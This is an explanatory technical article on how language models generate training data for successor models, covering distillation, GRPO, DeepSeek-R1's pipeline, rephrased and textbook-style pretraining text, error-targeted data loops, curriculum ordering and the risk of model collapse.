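# Training data generated by models for successor models: curriculum design and the risk of collapse

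## How one model's output becomes another model's training data

Language models learn from text, and much of that text now comes from other language models. Training data that a model wrote, rather than data written by people or recorded from the world, is usually called synthetic data. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, also counts data that another model generated only in part. The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The student may be smaller than the teacher, larger, or a copy of it. A student that replaces its teacher, and perhaps writes the data for the next model, is a successor. One round of training and writing is a generation.

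### Four ways to train on text

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on many pages about France, the model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

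Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a far smaller set of prompts, each paired with the kind of response the developer wants. A pretrained model may continue a question about refunds with three more questions about refunds, because lists of questions appear on web pages. Training on a few thousand examples of questions followed by answers teaches it to answer instead.

Distillation has two meanings. In the older, technical one, the student matches the teacher's whole list of probabilities at every position, so that it learns that "Lyon" was a less bad guess than "banana". In everyday use the teacher simply writes responses and the student fine-tunes on them. Lambert connects the two with a short identity. Write q for the teacher's distribution over texts and p for the student's:

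$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The left side is the loss in fine-tuning on teacher text, which is roughly how improbable that text is under the student, on average. H(q) is the randomness of the teacher's output, which training the student does not change. The last term measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and falls to zero when the two match. Fine-tuning on enough of a teacher's text therefore makes the student more like the teacher, in both good and bad respects.

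In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts a problem without an example solution to imitate, a verifier checks the attempt, and training makes correct attempts more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a program compared the model's final answer to each mathematics problem with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program ran tests. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they had no reliable way to grade them.

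### Comparing several attempts at one problem

A reward of 1 means little alone. On an easy problem it is what anyone would expect, and on a hard one it is news. The method behind R1-Zero, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), deals with this by having the model attempt each problem several times, 16 in this case, and scoring every attempt against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

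Here r is the reward, G the number of attempts, and A the "advantage", which sets how strongly training makes an attempt more or less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.87. A similar method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), compares each reward with the average of the other attempts and skips the division. For 4 successes in 16, it gives +0.80 and −0.27.

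If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, and every advantage is zero under either method. The same happens when all 16 succeed. (GRPO also has a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. It still acts, but it says nothing about the problem.) The quantity to watch is therefore the solve rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are correct. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that a group is wasted, for solve rate p, as

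$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem half the time, 16 attempts will almost never all fail. At a solve rate of 5%, they all fail 44% of the time, and at 1%, they all fail 85% of the time. One common fix, from *DAPO* (2025), is to draw more problems than needed and drop those where all attempts succeed or all fail. This keeps each batch full of useful problems, but the developer has already spent compute on the discarded attempts, and it doesn't help the model learn to solve problems whose true solve rate is zero.

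Such problems are common in hard problem sets. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set, even with 16 attempts at each problem. The paper's remedy was to give the model the start of a reference solution and let it finish. Any remedy has to be similar, because the student needs a hint, an explanation or an easier problem from another source, and a teacher model can write all of them.

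### What a teacher can write

Pretraining text is the largest kind of model-generated training data by volume. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company DatologyAI picked good web documents for the Trinity Large model and generated new versions of them as questions and answers, in a more instructive tone, or with the information packed more tightly. Suppose a travel blog mentions that water boils at about 95 °C in Denver because the air pressure is lower. The teacher model might keep that fact but present it as a question about why pasta cooks more slowly there, with the answer that the boiling water is cooler.

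A worked explanation takes an existing problem and adds the steps to the answer. Guo and colleagues give an example for a competition problem that asks for the only positive integer n that makes a quantity Sₙ a whole number. The model reduces Sₙ to √(n⁴ + 289), then rechecks its steps because the result "seems too simplified". If m is the whole number, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Only the factors 1 and 289 work, which gives n = 12, and the model substitutes 12 back in to get 145. A student model fine-tuned on this text is trained on the rechecking as well as the algebra.

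The third product is new problems with answers. DeepSeek's training set for logic included generated puzzles such as the game of 24. A typical puzzle would be to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. One solution is 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8), and a few lines of code can check any other. An ordinary program can generate these puzzles. Language models are useful when problems are harder to specify, and they can also generate the checks. DeepSeek had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests are not public. Because a faulty test rewards faulty programs, the developers then ran known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

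### Model text that arrives by accident

All of this is deliberate. Somebody chose the teacher model, wrote the prompt and knows roughly how much of the output went into training. Model text also reaches training sets because people post it online. Guo and colleagues state that DeepSeek-V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data deliberately added. They also noticed that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and accept that the base model may have absorbed knowledge from them. Nobody chose those answers for training or checked them, and nobody knows exactly how many there were.

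Shared datasets fall in between. NVIDIA's open Nemotron collections make up about 70% of the pretraining corpus in *Motif 3* (2026), and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also uses the Nemotron web corpus. Not all of this data is synthetic, but Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) cite the Nemotron web corpus in *NeMo Data Designer* as an example of a collection that includes machine-rephrased text. Text from a teacher model chosen by one company can therefore end up in the training data of several other companies' models.

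### How DeepSeek-R1 restarted from its own earlier checkpoint

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case of a model generating training data for its successor. DeepSeek first trained V3-Base with reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero, raising its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning. The developers used R1-Zero to generate training data and started again from V3-Base, rather than training R1-Zero further.

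DeepSeek first gathered thousands of problems, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the attempts with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this small set produced a checkpoint called Dev1, and reinforcement learning turned Dev1 into Dev2. DeepSeek then used Dev2 to generate solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds (writing, translation, factual questions) and fine-tuned the original V3-Base on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

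| Checkpoint | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base + reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 46.6 | 75.8 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base + small fine-tuning set | 59.0 | 71.7 | 66.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 + reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base + 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| R1 | Dev3 + reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 71.5 |

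Dev3 had no reinforcement learning of its own, only text to imitate, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME. It also scored slightly higher than Dev2, which had written most of its reasoning data, although the gap is about one problem on a 30-problem exam. Evidently, most of what reinforcement learning had found could be passed on as text. Creating the fine-tuning data took only about 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours. Some of it was lost, however, as R1 scored below R1-Zero on GPQA and got 78.8 against 88.1 on the 2024 Chinese national mathematics olympiad.

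DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train a successor and to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, which came from other developers. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text and is corrected using the teachers' probabilities.

### How common this is in leading models

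Models with published recipes now routinely train on synthetic data. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, and the model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. Sirovatka and colleagues don't give the exact synthetic share, but if nearly all the generated text went into the mix, it made up around two fifths. Other models use smaller amounts of synthetic data. Motif 3 uses synthetic questions and answers, A.X K2 uses new data from stronger open models and in-house ones, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic code reviews, rewrites and explanations.

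The largest closed developers confirm that they use synthetic data but say little about how much. A California law on training data requires developers to state whether they used synthetic data generation and allows them to explain why (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). The law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted documents when the law took effect. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms in one sentence that the company uses synthetic data. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, prepared under the EU's AI Act, lists synthetic data among the model's sources. It puts the total text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range on the form.

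Models depend more heavily on synthetic data after pretraining. Lambert argues in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that leading models need synthetic data to reach their best performance, and that it has largely replaced human writing as the source of fine-tuning responses. Human judgements of which response is better still matter, as do human-written benchmarks. Public fine-tuning sets grew from about 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 in 2025.

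### Two questions for the builder

Anyone who plans to train one model on another's text has to answer whether the student will learn anything new from it and whether the process still works when repeated.

The identity from earlier shows why the first is not trivial. If the student is an exact copy of the teacher and trains on the teacher's raw output, then p equals q, the distance between them is zero, and on average there is nothing to learn. If a verifier discards the wrong answers and the solve rate on a problem is s, the distance between the student and the surviving answers is −log₂ s bits. That is zero for a problem the student always solves and two bits for one it solves a quarter of the time. At a solve rate of zero, no answers survive and the student cannot learn from the problem, as under GRPO. In this setting, any new information comes from the verifier. In other pipelines it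 can come from a stronger teacher, from the human documents that a teacher rephrases, or from people who edit the results. DeepSeek's loop drew on reference answers, test suites and annotators.

A copy of a model learns nothing on average from that model's raw output, but any finite sample of the output varies by chance. A rare fact may not come up, for example, and training on the sample then makes the copy less likely to produce it. The next generation starts from that copy, and over many rounds the losses can add up to model collapse, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model output. DeepSeek's loop is weak evidence about collapse because it had only two rounds of data generation, filtered the output of both, and returned to the same base model each time.

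## Writing pretraining text: rephrasing documents or generating new ones

Developers produce synthetic pretraining text in two main ways. In rephrasing, a teacher model rewrites an existing document, so nearly all the facts come from that document. In textbook-style generation, the teacher starts from a topic or an outline and supplies most of the facts itself. Whether a student model learns anything new from synthetic text depends on where the information in it came from.

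### Rephrasing a web page

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) published their prompts for both procedures in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. To rephrase, they had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, rewrite individual pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. One prompt asked for a full article with the same content in Wikipedia-style English, and the results averaged about 550 tokens. Another asked for question-and-answer pairs covering the whole page. A simple filter then removed outputs that were far too short or too long.

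One of their sample pages is a shop listing for a Porsche 911 intercooler, with menu text mixed into the description. The rewritten article drops the menu and keeps the cooling area, the two finishes and the model years. It also calls the part "an ideal choice" for Porsche owners, which is not in the listing. The question-and-answer version wrongly gives the stock unit's cooling area as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The teacher took the facts from the listing but supplied the wording, the order, some sales language and one error.

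Rephrasing can also lose facts. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the original documents. The rewrites cut padding, but they probably cut some facts too.

### Generating a textbook

Kang and colleagues generated textbook-style text in two steps. Mistral first used a web page to write an outline for a ten-chapter textbook on the page's subject, aimed at schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then wrote each chapter in about 450 tokens, often with exercises and answers. The prompt for this second step included the outline but not the web page, so any fact missing from the outline had to come from Mistral's weights.

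In one sample, a page about baseball became an outline for a book on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training. The outline for Chapter 1 listed the team's two main training fields as Ed Smith Stadium and the Gulf Coast League, which was actually a league. Mistral had no page to check when it wrote the chapter, so it could only correct the mistake from memory or describe a ballpark that does not exist. However, the method turns one short page into about 5,000 tokens of explanation, much of which is not on any website.

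### From synthetic textbooks to trillions of rephrased tokens

The first approach was to generate textbook-style text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft used synthetic textbooks to teach a model to write code, and Microsoft's later phi models extended the idea to general text. According to Kang and colleagues, the developers of phi-4 argued that such text helps reasoning most when a model has little left to learn from ordinary web pages, but acknowledged that it is weakly grounded in facts and carries a higher risk of hallucination. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues proposed rephrasing existing documents instead, using a mix of half rephrased and half original text.

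Rephrasing has since become the standard method. It is now done on a far larger scale and in many formats besides the Wikipedia style. According to Greco and colleagues, rephrased and augmented web text usually contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens. NVIDIA rephrased about 2 trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC corpus, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Nemotron-CC includes question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions and lists of facts, as well as Wikipedia-style articles.

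### A comparison of more than 1,000 models

Until 2025 it was hard to compare these methods, because each team used its own models, data and tests. Kang and colleagues used one protocol to train more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. The main comparison used about 600 of these models to test Wikipedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and textbooks. Each type made up 33%, 67% or 100% of the training text, and unfiltered Common Crawl made up the rest. The baseline was Common Crawl alone. They measured loss (how badly a model predicts text) on 14 collections of English prose and a set of Wikipedia articles.

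With one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss as on web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. That sounds enormous, but loss falls very slowly with data. For a model of fixed size, Kang and colleagues fitted

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no amount of data removes, and B and β are constants. Take β = 0.3 for illustration. Halving the removable part of the loss then requires 2^(1/0.3), or about 10 times, as many tokens. A small improvement in loss can therefore equal a large saving in training.

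Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on web pages, and the fitted curves show them doing worse at larger model sizes. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than those trained on web text, especially at small data budgets. When textbooks made up a third of the mix, the models overtook the web-only baseline after about 20 billion tokens, but with two thirds textbooks they stayed behind it.

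About 400 more models were trained to test the mixing share more finely. The best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30% across run sizes. For question-and-answer text, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because the shares tested included 20% and 50% but none in between.

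Mixing rewrites with web pages may work better than using either alone partly because rewrites can fill gaps in web text, while web pages keep a wider vocabulary. Kang and colleagues looked at word frequencies and found gaps in every corpus. Their Common Crawl data, for instance, had few paragraph breaks of a kind common in the test texts, and models trained on it predicted those breaks badly. Such gaps can't be the whole explanation, because Common Crawl alone was closest to the test texts in word frequency and still did worse than the mixtures.

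Part of the speed-up may also come from cleaning, because the baseline was unfiltered web text. Rewriting removes menus and broken sentences, which a good filter would also remove.

### Choosing the prompt, the teacher and the source

Hugging Face's *The Synthetic Data Playbook* addresses that objection by comparing rewrites with DCLM, a carefully filtered web corpus. The company ran 90 experiments and generated over a trillion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed scores. In a typical experiment, a 1.2-billion-parameter student model was trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewrites and half original web text, and then tested on 12 benchmarks.

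| Format of the rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problem with worked solution | 15.31 |
| Table with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied question-and-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| *No rewrites (DCLM only)* | *13.77* |
| Wikipedia style | 13.14 |
| Extracted knowledge in textbook-like prose | 11.81 |

Rerunning the training with different random seeds moved scores by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little, but the gap between the maths format and the Wikipedia style is much larger. Wording within a prompt mattered far less than format. Correcting the typos in one published prompt did not improve results.

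Although their averages were higher, students trained on the new formats did worse than the DCLM baseline on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. Gains on science questions and reading comprehension made up for this. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the layout of the tests, since a student trained on millions of questions followed by answers has practised it. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing this effect with better data in general.

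A larger teacher helped surprisingly little. With the maths prompt, a teacher of 270 million parameters was too weak (13.80), one of 1 billion gave 15.31, and one of 27 billion gave 14.76. The plateau persisted with a student of 6.2 billion parameters. The main exception was a complicated prompt that asked the teacher to plan before rewriting, for which 4 billion parameters worked better than 1 billion. Kang and colleagues had found a similar plateau, but it began at a larger size. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was a better teacher than the 3-billion version, and the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one. Beyond the ability to follow the instruction, a teacher has little to add, because the document already contains most of what goes into the rewrite.

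The choice of model family made a bigger difference. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat five other small teachers, even though only 68% of its maths rewrites contained a complete solution, compared with 100% for Qwen 3 of the same size. But 115 of 1,000 Qwen outputs opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Niklaus and colleagues call this repetition template collapse and attribute SmolLM2's lead to its more varied output. The evidence for this is mixed. Across models, rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower student scores (−0.29), and when Hugging Face deliberately combined several prompts or teachers, the results were no better than with the best single one. SmolLM2's own fine-tuning had also included rewriting tasks, which may explain its lead just as well.

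The quality of the source document mattered mainly when the other half of the training text was also poor. Students trained on tutorials made from low-quality pages, plus those same pages, scored 9.63. Replacing the low-quality pages with high-quality ones, while keeping the tutorials, raised the score to 12.99, above the 11.82 from high-quality pages alone. So developers can make useful training text from pages they would normally discard, provided that good human text makes up the rest.

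For its final dataset, FinePhrase, Hugging Face had SmolLM2 write 486 billion tokens in the four new formats (maths, tables, frequently asked questions and tutorials). This took about 14,700 GPU-hours, compared with about 352,000 for an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens made with a 70-billion-parameter teacher. Hugging Face found no similarly efficient way to choose a prompt. A standard score for educational quality, applied to the rewrites, had almost no correlation with how well the students did, so developers still have to train a model on the rewrites to find out how well a prompt works.

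### Why the best share varies

Niklaus and colleagues found the best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text, about twice Kang and colleagues' share. Kang and colleagues measured loss on books, papers and web pages, which shows how well a student predicts ordinary human prose. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, which test question answering, a format that structured rewrites resemble.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found the same split within one set of experiments. With plenty of real text available and a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best share of SmolLM2's rewrites for predicting a broad range of text was 32%. For mathematics and code, the best share rose to 100%, because SmolLM2 had trained on better material in those subjects than the student's web corpus contained.

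Roberts and colleagues also counted the compute used to rewrite text, which earlier scaling studies had left out. Training a student with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, and a teacher with M parameters uses about 4M operations per rewritten token. If 32% of the training tokens are rewritten, a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher adds less than 2% to the compute needed to train a 22-billion-parameter student. For a 100-million-parameter student, the same rewriting would take more than three times as much compute as the training. This is one reason the best share of rewritten text rises with the compute budget, starting from under 10% in their smallest runs.

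They trained the 22-billion-parameter student to check the prediction. When rewrites made up 32% of its training text, its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, against 1.061 for an identical model trained only on real text. It also predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than its teacher, SmolLM2, which had used about ten times the computation, so the teacher's ability did not limit the student's. But a third of the average gain came from code, where the teacher had knowledge that the student's web corpus lacked. On C4, a collection of ordinary English web pages, the rewrites made almost no difference.

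Roberts and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes only from the teacher's extra knowledge by removing most of that knowledge. They trained a teacher of the same size as the student on the same 5 billion tokens of real text, used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to rewrite, and had it rephrase its own training documents. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, adding these rewrites beat the best result from repeating the real text alone. The rule that a copy of a model learns nothing from that model's raw output does not apply here, because the teacher had a real document in its prompt and the student started from scratch. The most likely explanation is that the student learns more from a document when it sees the same facts in different words.

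### An example with 9 billion real tokens

Suppose a developer has 9 billion tokens of Japanese web text and a training budget of 72 billion. With no synthetic text, the student reads everything eight times. If R is the rephrased share, D the budget and T the amount of real text, the number of passes over the real text is

$$\frac{(1-R)\,D}{T}$$

If rephrased text fills a third of the budget, the mix has 24 billion synthetic tokens and 48 billion real ones, which takes 5.3 passes over the developer's 9 billion tokens of real text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text for up to four passes works almost as well as training on fresh text. To stay within four passes, the developer needs slightly more rephrased text, enough to fill half the budget. A third would be enough if the developer had 12 billion tokens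 of real text, a sixth of the budget.

Kiyomaru, Oda and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models with Synthetic Data*, trained models with this budget and amount of real text. Their main comparison used a much larger share of synthetic text, seven eighths, which Qwen3-14B wrote. The scores are averages over four Japanese tests of reading, question answering and translation.

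| 72 billion training tokens | 1.8B student | 3.8B student | 7.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion real, read eight times | 0.410 | 0.340 | 0.366 |
| 9 billion real + 63 billion paraphrased | 0.501 | 0.511 | 0.584 |
| 9 billion real + 63 billion more real | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.520 |

For the smallest student, Kiyomaru and colleagues also tried just 9 billion paraphrased tokens, training on both the real and the paraphrased text four times. This half-and-half mix did only slightly worse than the full 63 billion paraphrased tokens. They did not test a mix with one-third paraphrased text, but it would probably score between this result and the 0.410 from pure repetition. Synthetic text also beat repetition in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), by 7.5% to 9.6% for a 400-million-parameter student and by 7.6% for one with 2 billion parameters.

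The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the paraphrases, which even beat fresh human text. When Kiyomaru and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on examples of the test tasks, the paraphrases' lead over repetition for the largest student shrank from 0.22 to 0.05, and the extra real text scored slightly higher than the paraphrases. Much of the original lead evidently came from practice with questions and answers, which a short fine-tuning run can supply. Qwen3-14B had also been trained on far more than 9 billion tokens of text, and some of that knowledge may have passed into the paraphrases.

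### When the student becomes the teacher

All of these experiments stop after one generation, and none uses the trained student to write data for another model. Kang and colleagues found that mixtures with rewrites beat web text alone, which counts against the claim that any synthetic text harms a model. But they say that longer-term degradation remains untested.

The original text in these mixtures was also unusually clean, because Roberts and colleagues kept only pages archived before 2023 to limit model-written text. A developer who needs fresh pages for a third or fourth generation of models cannot use that cutoff.

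Average scores could also miss the rare facts lost in each round of rewriting. If each round lost 5% of them and nothing restored them, about 40% would be gone after ten rounds. Fresh human documents would restore some of them, which is why Hugging Face regards collapse as a problem of closed loops that real developers avoid. In its playbook, it still names one case as a real concern, where frontier models write the training data for other frontier models in isolation. Kiyomaru and colleagues warn that repeated rounds could also amplify the teacher's biases and errors.

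## Fitting lessons to what the student can and cannot do

A pipeline that rephrases web pages produces the same text whatever the student can do. This matters little in pretraining, because the student starts with nothing. Later it becomes wasteful, since a student that reliably adds fractions gains almost nothing from another thousand fraction problems. A teacher model given the student's test results can instead write examples that target the student's weak points. Any capable model can do this with a suitable prompt, and a developer can also train a model specifically to teach.

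### Writing new examples from the student's mistakes

Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) built a loop of this kind in *LLM2LLM*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a small set of real examples and tested it on those same examples. For each one it still got wrong, GPT-3.5 wrote one new example that tested the same idea with different content. Lee and colleagues added these to the training set, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original student on the full set, and ran the loop ten times.

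One run started with only 74 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Fine-tuning on those alone gave a test score of 0.99%. Adding 391 problems generated by the loop raised the score to 19.56%. When the run started with all 7,473 real problems, the gain was smaller, from 36.0% to 41.2%.

Some of this is the effect of having more data, so comparisons at equal size are more informative. Ten rounds starting from 100 real problems produced 471 new ones and a score of 23.7%. Generating 490 new problems in a single round gave 16.3%, and adding 471 more real problems gave 19.9%. But extra real examples worked better than generated ones on TREC, where the student sorts questions by type, with scores of 89.2% and 78.8% respectively.

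Lee and colleagues had the teacher expand only real examples, never its own earlier ones. Suppose the student gets a share p of the examples wrong in every round. After j rounds, n real examples grow to

$$n(1+p)^j \quad\text{if the teacher also expands generated examples,}\qquad n(1+jp) \quad\text{if it expands only real ones.}$$

If a student starts with 100 real examples and gets half of all examples wrong in each round, ten rounds lead to about 5,800 examples when generated examples are expanded too, compared with 600 when only real ones are. When Lee and colleagues tried expanding generated examples too, they got 4,302 new problems instead of 471, and the score fell from 23.8% to 18.3%. Some of GPT-3.5's problems contained logical errors, and a new problem based on a faulty one can repeat its error.

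These experiments leave open whether the teacher has to see the student's mistakes, or whether several rounds of any new data would do. Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DataEnvGym*, a set of environments for comparing teachers. In the simplest environment, GPT-4o wrote training examples after seeing either a list of the student's errors or, for comparison, random training examples. They used a different student for each of three tasks: questions about images, competition maths and programming. On average, accuracy rose by 4.6 points when GPT-4o saw the errors and by 1.1 when it didn't. Without the errors, its examples made no difference for programming and slightly lowered the score for image questions.

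Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the teacher cut the average gain from 4.6 points to 0.8. The teacher here has to invent a problem and solve it correctly, whereas a bigger teacher adds little in rephrasing because the source document supplies the content.

Khan and colleagues also found that maths skills of middling difficulty, around 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, improved the most. Calculus, among the hardest skills, barely changed, and trigonometry, among the easier ones for this student, got slightly worse. Easy skills have little room to improve. For hard skills, the teacher may write poor questions, or the student may be unable to learn from good ones.

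### How much data the loop saves

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared the loop with a fixed dataset of the same size in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*. In each round they picked 1,000 seed questions, and GPT-4o wrote and answered a new question based on each. The student then restarted from its original weights and trained on all the data generated so far. Picking the seeds at random is equivalent to generating the whole dataset in advance, because the student then has no influence on the data.

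Across four maths and logic datasets, each with its own student, choosing seeds at random took 33% to 100% more examples to match the best selection method. At those rates, a developer who needs 6,000 well-targeted examples would need 8,000 to 12,000 untargeted ones.

The best selector overall was also one of the cheapest. Kessler and colleagues had the student answer each seed question and then computed the student's loss on its own answer:

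$$-\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{j} \log f_\theta(\hat y_j \mid x, \hat y_{<j})$$

Here x is the question, ŷ is the student's answer and f is the probability the student gives to each token of that answer. A high value indicates high uncertainty in the student's answer, and calculating it doesn't require a correct answer. Having GPT-4o grade the student's answers also helped somewhat, but it used far more teacher tokens, which would have been better used to write more examples. Selecting by scores from a separate reward model (a model trained to rate answers) did worse than random selection on the game of 24, because that model gives higher scores to long answers. Selecting questions the student answered wrongly, as in LLM2LLM, worked about as well as selecting by loss on three of the datasets but did worse than random selection on GSM8K.

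Selecting seed questions by difficulty controls the difficulty of the whole dataset much better than that of any single problem. The teacher changes questions so much when rewriting them that a hard seed often yields an easy problem. Over 1,000 questions these differences average out, and the median difficulty of the new set closely follows that of the seeds.

A student also far outperformed its teacher at the game of 24. The teacher, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 22.6% of the test puzzles, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 85.0% after training on 6,000 examples. The examples were built by working backwards from solved puzzles. For instance, replacing the first two numbers in 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24 with unknowns means that a × b must equal 104. Choosing 26 × 4 gives a new puzzle, 4, 8, 10 and 26, with a known solution. The student learned more from this construction and from a program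 that checked the results than from the teacher's skill at the game.

### Whether easy problems should come first

Many developers order training data from easy to hard, much as people usually learn arithmetic before algebra. Order also matters in reinforcement learning because, under GRPO, the student learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, and its solve rate on each problem changes as it improves.

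Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this for programming in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B acted as the teacher and wrote each problem. The same model, set to reason less, acted as the solver and attempted each problem, normally 32 times. The teacher then received the solve rate and some sample solutions and revised the problem, making it harder if the solve rate was above 65% and easier if it was zero. One problem asked for the number of ways that dice with faces from 2 to 6 can add up to a given total. The solver got it right in 7 of 8 attempts. After the teacher added a limit on the number of dice, the solver got it right in 2 of 8.

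After filtering, six rounds of revision left about four times as many usable problems as six independent attempts from the same starting material. But the solver in this process stood in for the models that Sancaktar and colleagues later trained, so the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" show how difficult the problems were for the solver, not for those models.

They first tested whether easier versions of a hard problem help a student learn to solve it. The teacher wrote 1,012 chains of three related problems. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find that sector at every point of a road network. The chains helped the student, Qwen3-8B, solve more of the medium and hard training problems than unrelated problems of matching difficulty did. The benefit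 on separate benchmarks was marginal.

Problem difficulty had a clearer effect. When the student trained on 3,036 problems of a single level, easy problems gave quick early gains, but mostly on easy test problems. Hard problems gave slow progress because correct attempts were rare. Medium problems gave the best balance, with higher scores on medium and hard test problems than training on easy ones. Ordering all the problems from easy to hard had the same weakness as using easy problems alone. Starting with medium problems and moving towards easier ones gave more balanced results, while starting with the hardest made results vary widely between runs. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a student's attempts less varied over time, so a student that starts with easy problems explores less when it reaches hard ones. They don't know whether the medium-first order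 is better than using medium problems throughout.

Other experiments found a different pattern or no consistent one, which suggests that a fixed easy-to-hard order is a poor choice. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on logic tasks. Training from easy to hard helped more on hard problems and the reverse order helped more on easy ones, but neither order did as well overall as a uniform mix. On synthetic deduction tasks, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage over random order, in fine-tuning or in reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025), the better direction depended on the student's ability, the complexity of the task and the measure of difficulty.

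An order that follows the student's progress is more promising. *AdaCuRL* (2025) found that such a schedule beat shuffled data but worked less well when a stronger model, rather than the student, estimated the difficulty.

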